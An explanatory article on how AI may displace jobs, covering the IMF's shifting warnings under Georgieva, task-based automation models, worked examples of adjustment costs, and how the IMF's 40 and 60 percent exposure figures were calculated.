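# Job losses from AI and the IMF's warnings about who bears the costs

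## What counts as a job lost to AI, and what does it cost to adjust?

Job losses from artificial intelligence (AI) are losses of paid work that result when employers use AI systems for tasks people used to do. Economists have argued for two centuries about how machines affect employment, mostly on farms, in factories and in routine clerical work. Now that AI systems can write, analyse and program, the debate also covers lawyers, accountants and software developers. Since 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has warned that AI will affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide and that the costs will fall unevenly.

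The IMF is an organisation of 191 member countries that advises governments on economic policy and can lend about 1 trillion dollars to members in financial difficulty. It studies jobs because a large fall in wages would reduce its members' tax revenue and increase what they must spend on support. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) lists this strain on public finances among the main risks of the transition to AI.

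The IMF's figure for jobs "affected" by AI measures exposure, meaning how far the tasks or abilities an occupation needs overlap with what AI can do. A translator in a highly exposed occupation may lose the job, keep it at lower pay, keep it and earn more, or lose it and start a better one a month later. A count of exposed jobs therefore doesn't show how many jobs are lost, and even a count of lost jobs doesn't measure how much the people who held them went on to lose.

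### How automation removes and creates work

Much of the research starts from a model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), in which production is a collection of tasks. An insurance clerk, for example, opens claims, checks them against the policy, writes to customers and calms down the angry ones. Machines can do only some of these tasks, and where either a machine or a person could do the work, the employer uses whichever is cheaper.

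Suppose software can check claims for less than a clerk costs. The task then passes from people to machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. On its own, this effect reduces the demand for labour. It also reduces the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

The same software also has a productivity effect, because it makes claims cheaper to process. Customers buy more of the cheaper service or spend what they save on something else. Both raise demand for people who do the tasks that machines have not taken over, in the insurance office or in a different business.

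AI also creates new tasks for people, such as auditing the software's decisions and handling appeals against them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their framework such tasks always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share. The effect has been large in the past. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about six in ten US workers in 2018 held jobs with titles created since 1940.

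A piece of accounting ties the effects together:

$$\text{total wages} = \text{value added} \times \text{labour share}$$

Suppose an industry has value added of 100 and a labour share of 60 percent, so workers receive 60. If automation cuts the labour share to 54 percent, value added has to grow by about 11 percent to keep total wages the same. If the new machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace and value added grows by 3 percent, total wages fall to about 56. Automation that lowers costs slightly can therefore be worse for workers than automation that lowers them a lot, because it takes over the same tasks but generates little extra income to spend on anyone else's work.

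In the model, either effect can be larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to industry data and attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. People may not be the cheaper choice for every new task, and in some models of more capable AI, machines do the new tasks as well.

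The accounting also treats labour as a single group. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review of the research, notes that reinstatement can occur upstream or downstream in the supply chain and may not benefit all types of worker equally. The auditor of the claims software may work for the company that sells it, in another country, and have a degree the clerk does not.

### One office, three outcomes

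How far the productivity effect protects jobs inside a business depends on how much more its customers buy when the price falls. Suppose an office employs 100 clerks and their pay is its only cost. AI raises output per clerk by 25 percent, and competition lowers the price in line with the cost per unit, from 100 to 80. The price elasticity of demand measures how customers respond. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent fall in price raises the quantity sold by about half a percent. If the elasticity, $\varepsilon$, is the same at every price, the office now needs $100 \times 1.25^{\varepsilon - 1}$ clerks.

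| Elasticity of demand | Price (was 100) | Units sold (were 100) | Clerks needed (were 100) | Customers' total spending (was 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 112 | 89 | 89 |
| 1 | 80 | 125 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 140 | 112 | 112 |

The software and the clerks' exposure to it are the same in every row, but the office loses eleven posts, loses none or gains twelve, depending on how its customers respond to lower prices, which no test of AI's abilities could reveal. In the IMF staff paper *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly note that employment in judicial services could grow even if AI makes judges and lawyers more productive, provided that lower fees lead people to use those services more.

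The effect on jobs depends largely on whether the price falls. If the office faces no competition and keeps the savings as profit, it sells the same 100 units and needs only 80 clerks, however elastic demand is.

If an economy has two such offices, one with an elasticity of 0.5 and the other with 1.5, employment goes from 200 to 201. The net employment effect, jobs created minus jobs destroyed, is a gain of one, but the gross loss is eleven. If the growing office hires the eleven clerks, nobody suffers much. If it is 500 miles away or needs people with different training, the eleven are out of work even though total employment has risen.

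Total employment often grows while established firms cut jobs. Esposito and Zhang, researchers at the company micro1, separated US job growth from 1982 to 1998, when computers spread through offices, into changes at new and existing firms. New firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year. Existing firms lost almost a million a year on net, and the shrinking firms among them cut more than that because expanding firms offset some of the losses. Total employment rose by about 1.8 million a year, though someone at an established firm might well have seen jobs disappear.

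### Layoffs, and hires that never happen

A firm that is not in a hurry can cut many jobs without dismissing anyone, because people leave jobs constantly. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Adjustment* puts US employment at roughly 160 million, with about 60 million hires and 60 million separations (people leaving a job for any reason) every year. At that average rate, an office of 100 loses 37 or 38 people a year, so it could shrink to 89 in under four months by not replacing people who leave. Many offices would take longer, because the average includes dismissals and jobs that turn over several times a year.

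A layoff hurts someone who already had the job, such as a clerk who may have a mortgage sized to the salary. When a firm doesn't hire in the first place, the person hurt is an applicant, often a young one, who stays longer in education, takes a worse job, or keeps applying. That applicant isn't counted in layoffs and usually doesn't know that AI played a part.

AI may so far have reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in dismissals. The brief also gives reasons to doubt companies that blame layoffs on AI, since some appear to be freeing cash for AI investment or undoing pandemic-era over-hiring. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, told a panel at Davos in January 2026 that the tasks AI eliminates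 are usually those of entry-level jobs, as Fortune (2026) reported. Counts of announced layoffs can therefore mislead, because they include cuts that AI did not cause and omit hires that it prevented.

### The price of one lost job

Adjustment costs are what workers and places lose when they shift to new jobs or industries: time without work, lower pay afterwards, retraining, moving, and lost income in the local economy. The first two are easy to calculate. Suppose one of the eleven clerks earned 50,000 dollars a year, spends six months without work, and then takes a job that pays 15 percent less.

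- Six months without pay costs 25,000.
- Pay that is 7,500 a year lower, for the remaining nine and a half years of a decade, costs 71,250.
- The ten-year total is 96,250, nearly two years' salary.

Discounting future losses at 3 percent a year reduces the total to about 86,000. The 15 percent is an assumption for illustration, and studies of past layoffs have measured actual losses. The total leaves out any raises the clerk would have received in the old job, course fees and moving costs. It also leaves out unemployment benefit, which would reduce the clerk's loss by shifting part of it to taxpayers.

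The clerk incurs almost three quarters of the loss after returning to work. A colleague who moves straight into the lower-paid job, with no unemployment, loses 75,000 over the decade. Another who spends the same six months out of work and then returns to the old salary loses 25,000. The unemployment rate would count only the second colleague, whose loss is a third the size of the first's. A low unemployment rate is therefore reassuring about the number of jobs but weak evidence of how much displaced workers have lost.

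How many people face costs like these depends on how quickly the jobs disappear. If careers last forty years, about one worker in forty retires each year, and the office could go from 100 clerks to 89 in four to five years through retirement alone. Jaumotte and colleagues similarly reason that labour force turnover can help a whole economy absorb a change far more easily if it takes a working generation than if it arrives within a few years.

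Esposito and Zhang made rough estimates of how the speed of AI improvement affects working hours. They simulated a permanent 50 percent gain in AI efficiency in an economy where existing products need time to find more buyers. When the whole gain arrived at once, paid hours fell by 4.6 percent immediately and took about three years to recover. When it was spread over seven years, hours fell by about a quarter of a percent. The model measures total hours for one representative household, whose members share every loss. In an actual labour market, the people who lose hours can be different from those who gain them when the total recovers.

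### Three claims about absorption

People who are calm about AI and jobs often point out that economies have always absorbed displaced workers, those who lose a job to new technology or another lasting change in demand. This claim can mean any of the following.

1. The economy keeps enough jobs. Total employment holds up, whoever fills the posts.
2. The same people find comparable work, with similar pay and security.
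3. The same places recover the employment and income they lost.

Jobs may remain nationally, displaced workers may find comparable work, and their towns may recover, but any of these can happen without the others. Clerks who move from a declining town to a booming city may all find comparable work, but their departure leaves the town poorer. A town may attract a new employer that recruits graduates from elsewhere, so its employment figures recover while its former clerks are no better off. National employment can rise in both cases. Testing each one takes different evidence. National totals are enough to test whether jobs remain, but only records that follow individuals for years can show whether the same people found comparable work, and only local data can show whether a place recovered.

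Georgieva has described an economy in which total employment holds up but comparable work is harder to find. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, reported her remarks to a panel that October. She called the net impact on jobs positive, partly because people enriched by the AI boom spend money that supports service jobs. She added that "services don't pay a lot", and that young people who would once have gone into routine professional jobs now serve coffee at Starbucks. Georgieva (2026), *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, published the day before, describes a brighter prospect, in which displaced workers may move to new roles or firms and share in higher productivity. Both outcomes can happen, to different people, and either group could be described as "absorbed".

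In poorer countries, a displaced worker's new job can fall further short of the old one. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, modelled a Latin American economy in which about half of all work is informal, outside labour law and social insurance. In the model, when cheaper AI replaces workers in formal jobs, they move into informal ones. They are still working, so the first claim holds, but they have lost the protections of their old jobs. The model cannot put a monetary value on that loss because it assumes that wages are equal in the two sectors.

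### The lump of labour

The most common argument for optimism is that people who fear mass job losses are committing what economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work machines take on is lost to people. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, makes this accusation in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay that partner David George wrote in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The IMF's article on the economics of adjustment makes the same charge more mildly.

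The belief is mistaken, as the clerks' office shows. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers' total spending on the service falls from 100 to about 89. Customers can now spend the other 11, which the eleven surplus clerks used to earn, on something else. *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that savings come back as higher wages, higher profits or lower prices, and that the new demand creates jobs, mostly in existing occupations such as personal training. If people spend all the savings on other people's work, the money can pay for about eleven jobs at the clerks' old salary.

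The argument about recycled spending concerns the quantity of work. It supports the claim that the economy keeps enough jobs, but only partly, because the new spending has to go to people rather than machines. It does not show whether the displaced clerks will get new jobs at a gym, whether they will find comparable work, or whether their town will recover. Someone who expects eleven clerks to lose 96,250 dollars each can accept the whole argument, because that expectation does not assume a fixed amount of work.

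The IMF article concedes this. Soon after dismissing the fallacy, it lists what nobody yet knows about the new work, including "who will do it, or where it will be located". *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world*, a commentary from the news agency Reuters, accepts that savings spent elsewhere help to create new jobs over time, but still sees a real risk that governments and central banks will act too slowly to repair the disruption in the meantime. The delay matters because a clerk who has been out of work for six months is already 25,000 dollars worse off.

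## What has the IMF warned about, and how has its message changed?

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, has compared AI's effect on jobs to a tsunami since May 2024. In 2026 the IMF also published an article that describes the fear of machines destroying work as an old one that most historical evidence contradicts. Both views can appear under the IMF's name partly because several kinds of author write for it, and few of them speak officially for the institution.

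### Who speaks for the IMF

The IMF's best-known warnings about AI and jobs come from staff research and from Georgieva's speeches, interviews and blog posts. They are not formal IMF positions, which come from the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries.

IMF staff research carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the Fund, its Board or its management. The notice appears on Working Papers, which the IMF publishes "to elicit comments and to encourage debate", and on Staff Discussion Notes. It also appears on IMF Notes, short papers meant to reach member governments quickly, such as the one by Barhoumi and colleagues. The IMF Blog has a similar notice, for example on a post by Bhatt, the editor of the Fund's magazine. A blog post by the managing director therefore formally gives her own view, though many readers will take it as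 the Fund's.

In her address to the October 2025 annual meetings, Georgieva said that her insights "reflect the collective wisdom" of the IMF's staff (IMF, 2025). The closest thing to an official IMF view is its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, which names young people and middle-income workers as the groups that may face the greatest pressure unless countries invest heavily in education and retraining.

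### From robots to the first "tsunami"

Some IMF economists were worried about automation well before ChatGPT. In their working paper *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution? (The Correct Answer is Yes)*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) concluded from a model that automation is "good for growth and bad for equality". In their main version of the model, real wages fall at first and eventually rise, but this can take generations. The paper warns about pay and inequality more than unemployment, since people could stay in work throughout and still spend their whole careers on lower wages.

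In June 2023, Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-in-command, added job losses to the Fund's message. *The IMF's No. 2 official says experts were wrong* (Prakash, 2023) reports that she criticised experts for ignoring the jobs that earlier automation destroyed, and warned that governments did not have the "luxury of time" to regulate AI.

The 40 percent figure comes from a January 2024 Staff Discussion Note by eight IMF economists. One of them, Melina, presented it in a set of slides, *Gen-AI*, which repeats the notice that the views are the authors' own. Georgieva introduced the note to a wider public in a blog post, which the news agency IPS reprinted as *AI Will Transform the Global Economy* (2024). She wrote that AI could lift global growth and incomes but "could also replace jobs and deepen inequality", and that the net effect was "difficult to foresee". She was no more pessimistic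 in an interview that week with the news agency AFP, which motoring.co.za (2024) published under a headline about "tremendous opportunity".

Four months later, at an event in Zurich on 13 May 2024, she sounded more alarmed. She used the word "tsunami" and warned that people and businesses had very little time to prepare, as Confino (2024) reported in *AI will hit the labor market like a 'tsunami,' IMF chief warns*. Confino wrote that AI "will hit" the labour market, but Asia Business Daily's *IMF Managing Director* reported that it was already doing so. She also said that AI could bring a tremendous increase in productivity if countries managed it well, and more misinformation and inequality if they did not.

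Gopinath gave a different account of the timing later that month. In a speech in Switzerland, *Crisis Amplifier?* (2024), she described how AI could make the next economic downturn worse. Ma (2024), in *IMF official delivers stark warning on AI's potential*, reported her view that the disruption might not become apparent until a downturn came. By November she was more definite, and Fortune (2024) reported her as saying that workers would not be widely replaced until a recession. A firm can put off reorganising its offices while sales are rising, but if it has to cut costs quickly, it may replace staff with software it has already tried. If she is right, employment figures will show little sign of the disruption while the economy does well.

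### "Already" hitting the labour market

At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2025, Georgieva said AI was "already like a tsunami hitting the labour market", according to The National (2025). She said AI would affect 60 percent of jobs in rich countries, 40 percent in emerging economies and 26 percent in low-income countries. Lower exposure also has a drawback for poor countries, because AI cannot raise productivity in work it does not affect.

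At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, her warning now centred on young people and their first jobs. Business Today's *AI 'tsunami' will leave young workers & middle class at risk* (2026) reported that she also named the middle class. She complained that AI was moving very fast and "we don't know how to make it inclusive". At another Davos session, on a stage hosted by the United Arab Emirates, she talked about the gap between countries. Dayanand's *AI tsunami could disrupt 40% of jobs worldwide, IMF chief warns* reported her fear that places with better schools, infrastructure and preparation for AI would pull further ahead of the rest.

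At Davos in January, she also had some good news. According to Fortune (2026), she argued that higher pay at the top can benefit people on low wages, since well-paid workers spend money on services nearby. In Bangkok that October, she described much the same jobs as a disappointment for the graduates who had to take them. The mechanism was the same, but her focus had shifted from whether low-wage workers would gain to whether young people would get the careers they had expected.

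One statistic has changed as Georgieva has repeated it. In *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026), a blog post published nine days before the Davos panel, she wrote that one in ten job postings in advanced economies asked for a new skill. At Davos, according to Business Today, she said that about one in ten jobs had already been "enhanced by AI". By October, Kurtenbach reported her saying that about 10 percent of jobs might be transformed or newly created, and Daly (2026), in *Tackling AI's Labor Paradox*, wrote of skilled jobs that did not exist before. A posting for an ordinary accountant who can use a new program would count towards the first figure but not the last. Reporters may have introduced some of the changes, and the October figure may rest on newer research. Even so, a measure of the skills employers ask for in job postings should not be presented as a count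 of new jobs.

The firmest statement of harm came in an interview with India Today in February 2026. "Already there is evidence that the impact on the labour market is very significant," Business Today (2026) quoted her as saying. Her example was the strong demand for well-paid AI jobs in the United States, so not all of her evidence was about job losses. In March, Business Today (2026) published what appears to be another version of the same interview, in which she named worker displacement and a widening gap between "the haves and the have-nots" among the main risks.

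In April 2026 Barhoumi and colleagues published the lessons of a workshop and scenario-planning exercise that the IMF had held the previous December. They considered how AI could affect the world's economies and financial systems, not only jobs. They listed strain on public finances among the main risks, and Georgieva stressed the same risk in Bangkok six months later.

### The IMF's own case for absorption

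The IMF's plainest reassurance is in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Adjustment*, also from 2026. It names no individual author, but parts are written in the institution's voice ("We are strengthening our surveillance"). It states, "Technological progress has created more jobs than it has destroyed," and expects the same of AI. It also argues that bad policy would be a more likely cause of any mass unemployment than the technology itself.

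The article's evidence is mostly historical. Mechanised looms displaced handloom weavers, word processors reduced the need for typists, and online booking displaced travel agents, yet total employment rose in the long run as railways, electricity and computing created new occupations. The article also relies on a 2023 systematic review of more than 100 studies, which found that technology creates more jobs than it displaces. The review seems to be the journal version of *Technology and jobs*.

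This evidence supports the first of the three claims about absorption, that the economy keeps enough jobs. Total employment could have held up even if every typist had ended up in worse-paid work. The article acknowledges that the gains "were neither automatic nor immediate", and mentions a period in early nineteenth-century Britain when output grew quickly but wages barely rose. It also forecasts weaker demand for middle-skill and entry-level workers, at least in the near term. Georgieva worries about the same groups, but she emphasizes their losses, while the article emphasizes total employment.

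According to Daly, Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and not a member of the Fund's management, also said at the annual meetings in Bangkok that every past wave of technology had created more jobs than it destroyed. But he said AI might not follow this pattern because it could automate the new jobs it creates. He added that it is easy to see which jobs are disappearing and hard to identify the ones that will appear.

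### Bangkok, October 2026

Georgieva spoke about AI often in the month of the meetings. Associated Press's *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt* (2026) reported that in a speech on 7 October she named the AI boom, heavy borrowing and wars as pressures on the world economy, and asked governments to act faster on debt and inequality. In Bangkok on 12 October, she returned to her tsunami metaphor, now describing "a slow-moving tsunami" but a "tsunami nonetheless", as quoted in The Irish Times' *'A slow-moving tsunami'* (2026).

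Her main concern that day was young people. Fore (2026) reported in *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming* that she said they would normally start in routine jobs and work their way up, but those first jobs may no longer be there. If those jobs disappear, young people may never get their careers started.

She also worried about tax. Fore reported her argument that disruption in the labour market leads people to spend less, which reduces government revenue. The Irish Times described a second danger, that AI will shift the economy from labour towards capital. This can reduce revenue even if everybody keeps a job. If national income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital, a government that taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent collects 26. If the labour share drops to 54 percent, it collects 25.4, about 2 percent less, from the same total income.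 These tax rates are illustrative, but the same shift would reduce revenue wherever a government taxes wages more heavily than profits.

Three days later, on 15 October, the IMF published Georgieva's blog post *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*. She wrote that it was too early to predict the toll on employment and that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market", but that the nature of work was changing and the change would probably speed up. She hoped AI would add around half a percentage point a year to growth over the next decade, which would leave the world economy about 5 percent larger than otherwise. In February, in a speech that the IMF published as *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Enhancing Countries' Preparedness* (2026), she had put the possible boost to productivity at up to 0.8 percentage points a year. That figure was higher, but it was an upper limit,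 so the two don't conflict.

On 16 October she told a panel that the risks of AI might exceed its opportunities without proper safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026). Her address to the Board of Governors the same day dealt more with economic differences between countries. As Xinhua reported in *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026), the IMF's average growth forecast for 2026 was 3.1 percent, unchanged from a year earlier. But countries that lead in technology, such as the United States, China and India, were getting large upgrades, while war and inflation had worsened the outlook elsewhere.

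### Can there be a tsunami and no apparent impact?

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the 40 percent figure, which Georgieva has attached to different outcomes and different deadlines.

| Date | Share of jobs | What AI does to them | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 40% worldwide, 60% in advanced economies | "affect" | within two years | Asia Business Daily |
| February 2025 | 60% in advanced economies | enhance, make more productive, transform or eliminate | a "short period of time" | The National |
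| February 2026 | 40% worldwide, 60% in advanced economies | enhance, make more productive or replace | the next few years | Business Today |
| 15 October 2026 | about 40% worldwide, 60% in advanced economies | none stated; the jobs are "exposed" | no date | Georgieva |

The two years in the first row ended in May 2026. Whether the forecast failed is hard to say, because "affected" covers jobs that AI improves as well as jobs it eliminates. The exposure figure does not specify when jobs will be affected, so the deadlines are a separate forecast of how quickly employers will act. Only the October wording claims no more than the figure measures, and it is compatible with any employment data.

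Another explanation is that AI is shifting demand between groups of workers without reducing the total. Georgieva made this point on the day of the tsunami remark, when she asked her audience to "burst the myth that AI is shrinking demand for people". According to Fore, she said that AI was shifting demand, but that this might not remain true. In Bangkok, Macklem said that the data showed effects in certain professions in most countries, but none in the aggregate. Georgieva wrote in her blog post that in Asia and the Pacific, employers' demand fell by about 10 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI, while demand for people who can use AI grew.

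A fall of that size could easily go unnoticed in national totals. Suppose an economy has 160 million jobs, a tenth of them in highly exposed occupations, and hiring in those occupations falls by 10 percent. If people normally join and leave at the average US rate, the occupations will be 3 or 4 percent smaller after a year, a loss of about half a million jobs. Total employment would be down by around a third of one percent, and slightly faster hiring elsewhere would hide that. "No apparent impact on the job market" would still be a fair description of the headline figures, even though applicants had missed out on half a million jobs.

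The tsunami warning is mainly a forecast, while the blog post describes the data so far. Gopinath's argument about recessions suggests why the two might differ for a while, and so does Georgieva's description of the boom. She wrote that AI investment was raising demand in the short run, especially in the United States and in the Asian countries that supply the hardware. She also described a severe case in which a fall in AI companies' share prices spreads losses around the world. If Gopinath is right, such a crash would remove the spending that now supports employment and give firms a reason to automate in the same year.

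These explanations fit October 2026 well but the earlier remarks less well. "Very significant" in February is consistent with "no apparent impact" in October only if the February phrase referred to changes in skills, pay and openings, and the October phrase to total employment. That is a generous reading, because Georgieva didn't make the distinction in the February quotation, and people who heard "a tsunami hitting the labour market" were unlikely to infer it. The evidence fits "slow-moving" better than the earlier "already".

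The forecast also needs to be testable, since calm figures can always mean that the job losses are still to come. A recession would test it. If exposed occupations had no heavier job losses in a recession than similar occupations where AI is of little use, Gopinath's explanation for the calm would look doubtful, and a later return of the tsunami warning would deserve less weight.

### Too alarming or too late

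People who think the alarm is exaggerated usually start from the employment figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported in July that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg contrasted this finding with warnings of a white-collar "bloodbath" from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. McCrory's reading of the data is close to what Georgieva wrote three months later, so it counts against her use of "already" but doesn't settle whether her forecast is right. The Andreessen Horowitz essay that called the AI job apocalypse a fantasy also disputes the forecast, arguing that people will always want more work done.

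Models have improved so much since 2024 that the older complaint that AI was not good enough to do much damage is now a weak reason for calm. Confino's report on the Zurich speech quoted Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI consultancy Faculty, who thought hype had led people to overestimate AI and compared it with the long wait for driverless cars. His comparison may still be useful for judging how quickly firms will reorganise around AI.

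The IMF's article on adjustment makes a more practical objection to alarm, warning that "generalized fear about job losses" could push governments into regulation that slows the spread of AI, or into protecting jobs in industries that need to shrink. On this view, the rhetoric can hurt workers by making a harmful response more likely. The article does not name Georgieva, and she also asks governments in her blog post to keep labour markets flexible.

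Critics on the opposite side say everyone is moving too slowly, and they mostly blame governments. Global Issues' *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State* (2026), an opinion piece, builds on the IMF's own warning about tax revenue. It argues that when fewer people pay in and more need help, governments tend to raise consumption taxes and fees and tighten the rules for benefits, which further hurts people who have already lost work. This is awkward for the IMF because Georgieva's address in Bangkok also urged finance ministers to cut deficits.

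Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the president of Singapore, who shared the stage with her on 12 October, also argued against waiting for a crisis. Fore's report gives the figures behind his concern: 74.4 percent of Singapore's university graduates found full-time work in 2025, down from 79.4 percent a year earlier. The figures do not show how much of the drop was due to AI. He argued that graduates who wait a year for work then have to compete with the next year's graduates, and meanwhile lose experience and trust in the future. If so, responding late is harmful even when the problem turns out to be temporary.

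In June 2026 Georgieva told a Bloomberg podcast that the IMF had missed how much anger globalisation was causing. Bloomberg's *World is not ready for shocks that are piling up* (2026) reported that she wanted to avoid a repeat with AI. According to a summary by the consultancy Global Advisors, she explained that the Fund and others had looked at the world economy, which was doing better as a whole, and paid too little attention to the communities that were losing out.

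## Where do the IMF's figures of 40 and 60 percent of jobs come from?

The figures are the shares of workers, 40 percent worldwide and 60 percent in advanced economies, whose occupations rank in the half more exposed to AI. Both come from a January 2024 staff note by Cazzaniga, Melina and six other economists. They took scores for how far each occupation overlaps with what AI can do, split the occupations at the median score, and counted the workers in each half. Most of the doubts about the figures concern the scores and the choice of the median.

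### Scoring exposure

The exposure scores come from an index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. It covers ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. People recruited online rated how closely each application relates to each ability. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) reports that oral comprehension, for example, has a rating of 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. An ability's exposure to AI, $A_j$, is the sum of its ten ratings.

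The next step uses O*NET, a US government database of nearly 1,000 occupations. For each occupation it records how common an ability is in the work, $L_{ij}$, and how important it is, $I_{ij}$. The exposure of occupation $i$ is a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

$$\text{AIOE}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} A_j \, L_{ij} \, I_{ij}}{\sum_{j} L_{ij} \, I_{ij}}$$

Suppose there were only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 6 and lifting strength with an exposure of 1. If comprehension has a weight of 20 and strength a weight of 2 in an office job, the job scores (6 × 20 + 1 × 2) / 22, or 5.5. A warehouse job with a weight of 6 for comprehension and 16 for strength scores 2.4.

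Because the score is an average, one ability that AI lacks lowers it only a little, even if nobody could do the job without that ability. A high score also doesn't show whether AI would help workers or replace them, because Felten and colleagues designed the index to be neutral on that.

### Adjusting for complementarity

Pizzinelli and colleagues tried to answer it with a second score, potential complementarity (θ). They looked in O*NET for job features that might make people unwilling to leave the work to unsupervised AI, or that would make doing so technically difficult. They chose eleven of 57 such features, grouped them into five components, and added the amount of training the job requires as a sixth.

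The 2024 note uses judges and clerical workers as its examples of high and low complementarity. The table shows the calculation for each, using component scores invented for illustration.

| Component | Features of the job | Judge | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | talking face to face, public speaking | 85 | 55 |
| Responsibility | for outcomes, for other people's health | 50 | 40 |
| Physical conditions | working outdoors, being close to others | 20 | 30 |
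| Criticality | consequences of errors, freedom and frequency of decisions | 85 | 55 |
| Routine | little automation so far, unstructured work | 80 | 50 |
| Skills | education and training required | 100 | 40 |
| **θ (average divided by 100)** | | **0.70** | **0.45** |

The real scores run from 0.31, for people who cut and trim materials by hand, to 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. The median is 0.58. Pizzinelli and colleagues then reduce each occupation's exposure according to how far its θ lies above the minimum:

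$$\text{C-AIOE}_i = \text{AIOE}_i \times \bigl(1 - (\theta_i - \theta_{\text{MIN}})\bigr)$$

Suppose the judge and the clerk both have an exposure of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's adjusted exposure is 0.9 × (1 − 0.39), or 0.55, and the clerk's is 0.9 × (1 − 0.14), or 0.77. They started level, but the clerk now looks much more likely to be replaced. The adjustment can never remove more than 47 percent of an occupation's exposure, which is what the surgeons get. (The annex to the 2024 note drops a bracket from this formula, and anyone who follows it literally will give the surgeons a negative exposure.)

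### From occupations to countries

Melina and colleagues calculated the 40 and 60 percent figures without the adjusted score, which is useful for ranking occupations by risk. They kept exposure and complementarity separate and split occupations at the median of each. An occupation above both medians, such as judge, has high exposure and high complementarity. The clerk is above the median for exposure, but a θ of 0.45 is below the median of 0.58, so the clerk has high exposure and low complementarity. All occupations below the exposure median, from dishwashers to performers, form a single low-exposure group, because complementarity matters little when AI applies to little of the work.

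Employment data turn these groups into national shares. Suppose a country has 100 workers and only four occupations, with 27 judges, 33 clerks, and the rest dishwashers and farm workers. Its judges and clerks are highly exposed, so the share is 60 percent. In another such country with 8 judges and 18 clerks, the share is 26 percent. Each occupation has the same score in both countries, so the shares differ only because the mix of jobs does.

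Those are the note's results for advanced and low-income economies. The note uses employment data from the International Labour Organization, and its averages give more weight to countries with more working-age people.

| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Total highly exposed | Low-complementarity part of that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% | 55% |
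| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 40% | 60% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% | 69% |

Poorer countries have fewer exposed jobs, but the last column, calculated from the others, shows that a larger share of those jobs are like the clerk's, with low complementarity to AI. This qualifies the usual message that poorer countries face less disruption. Complementarity can vary widely even within a region. Hennig and Khan (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia's Economies*, rate about 40 percent of jobs in Singapore as highly complementary to AI and only 3 percent in Laos.

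Exposure also varies widely within each country group. Almost 70 percent of British workers are in highly exposed occupations, compared with 60 percent of Americans. Among emerging markets, the share is 41 percent in Brazil and 26 percent in India, where far more people work on farms.

The occupational data for most countries are coarse. The international classification used in the note groups judges with dancers as "legal, social and cultural professionals", although a dancer's work has little overlap with AI. This may also explain why surgeons have low exposure in the 2023 paper but appear among the high-exposure occupations in the 2024 note, since the classification combines them with other doctors. Finer data were available for six countries, including the UK, the US, Brazil and India.

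### Is the low-income figure 26, 28 or 23 percent?

allAfrica (2026), carrying a story from the Nigerian newspaper Daily Trust, reported that Georgieva gave a figure of 23 percent for low-income countries in October 2026, at the Bangkok panel where she spoke of a slow-moving tsunami. Thai PBS, the Thai public broadcaster, reported the same figure in *เตือนสึนามิ AI เปลี่ยนโลก กระทบตำแหน่งงาน 40% ทั่วโลก*, so a reporter's mistake is unlikely. The figure had already changed from 26 percent in January, when the new staff note by Jaumotte and colleagues put it at 28 percent, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania*.

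According to the Daily Trust story, Georgieva said exposure is lower in poorer countries because they are slower to adopt AI. Slower adoption cannot explain the change from 26 to 23 percent, at least if she was using the 2024 method, which doesn't measure adoption. Low-income countries score low because so many of their people work in farming and other manual jobs. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an IMF study of sub-Saharan Africa, lists low adoption and the large share of employment in low-exposure sectors as separate reasons to expect small gains from AI under current conditions.

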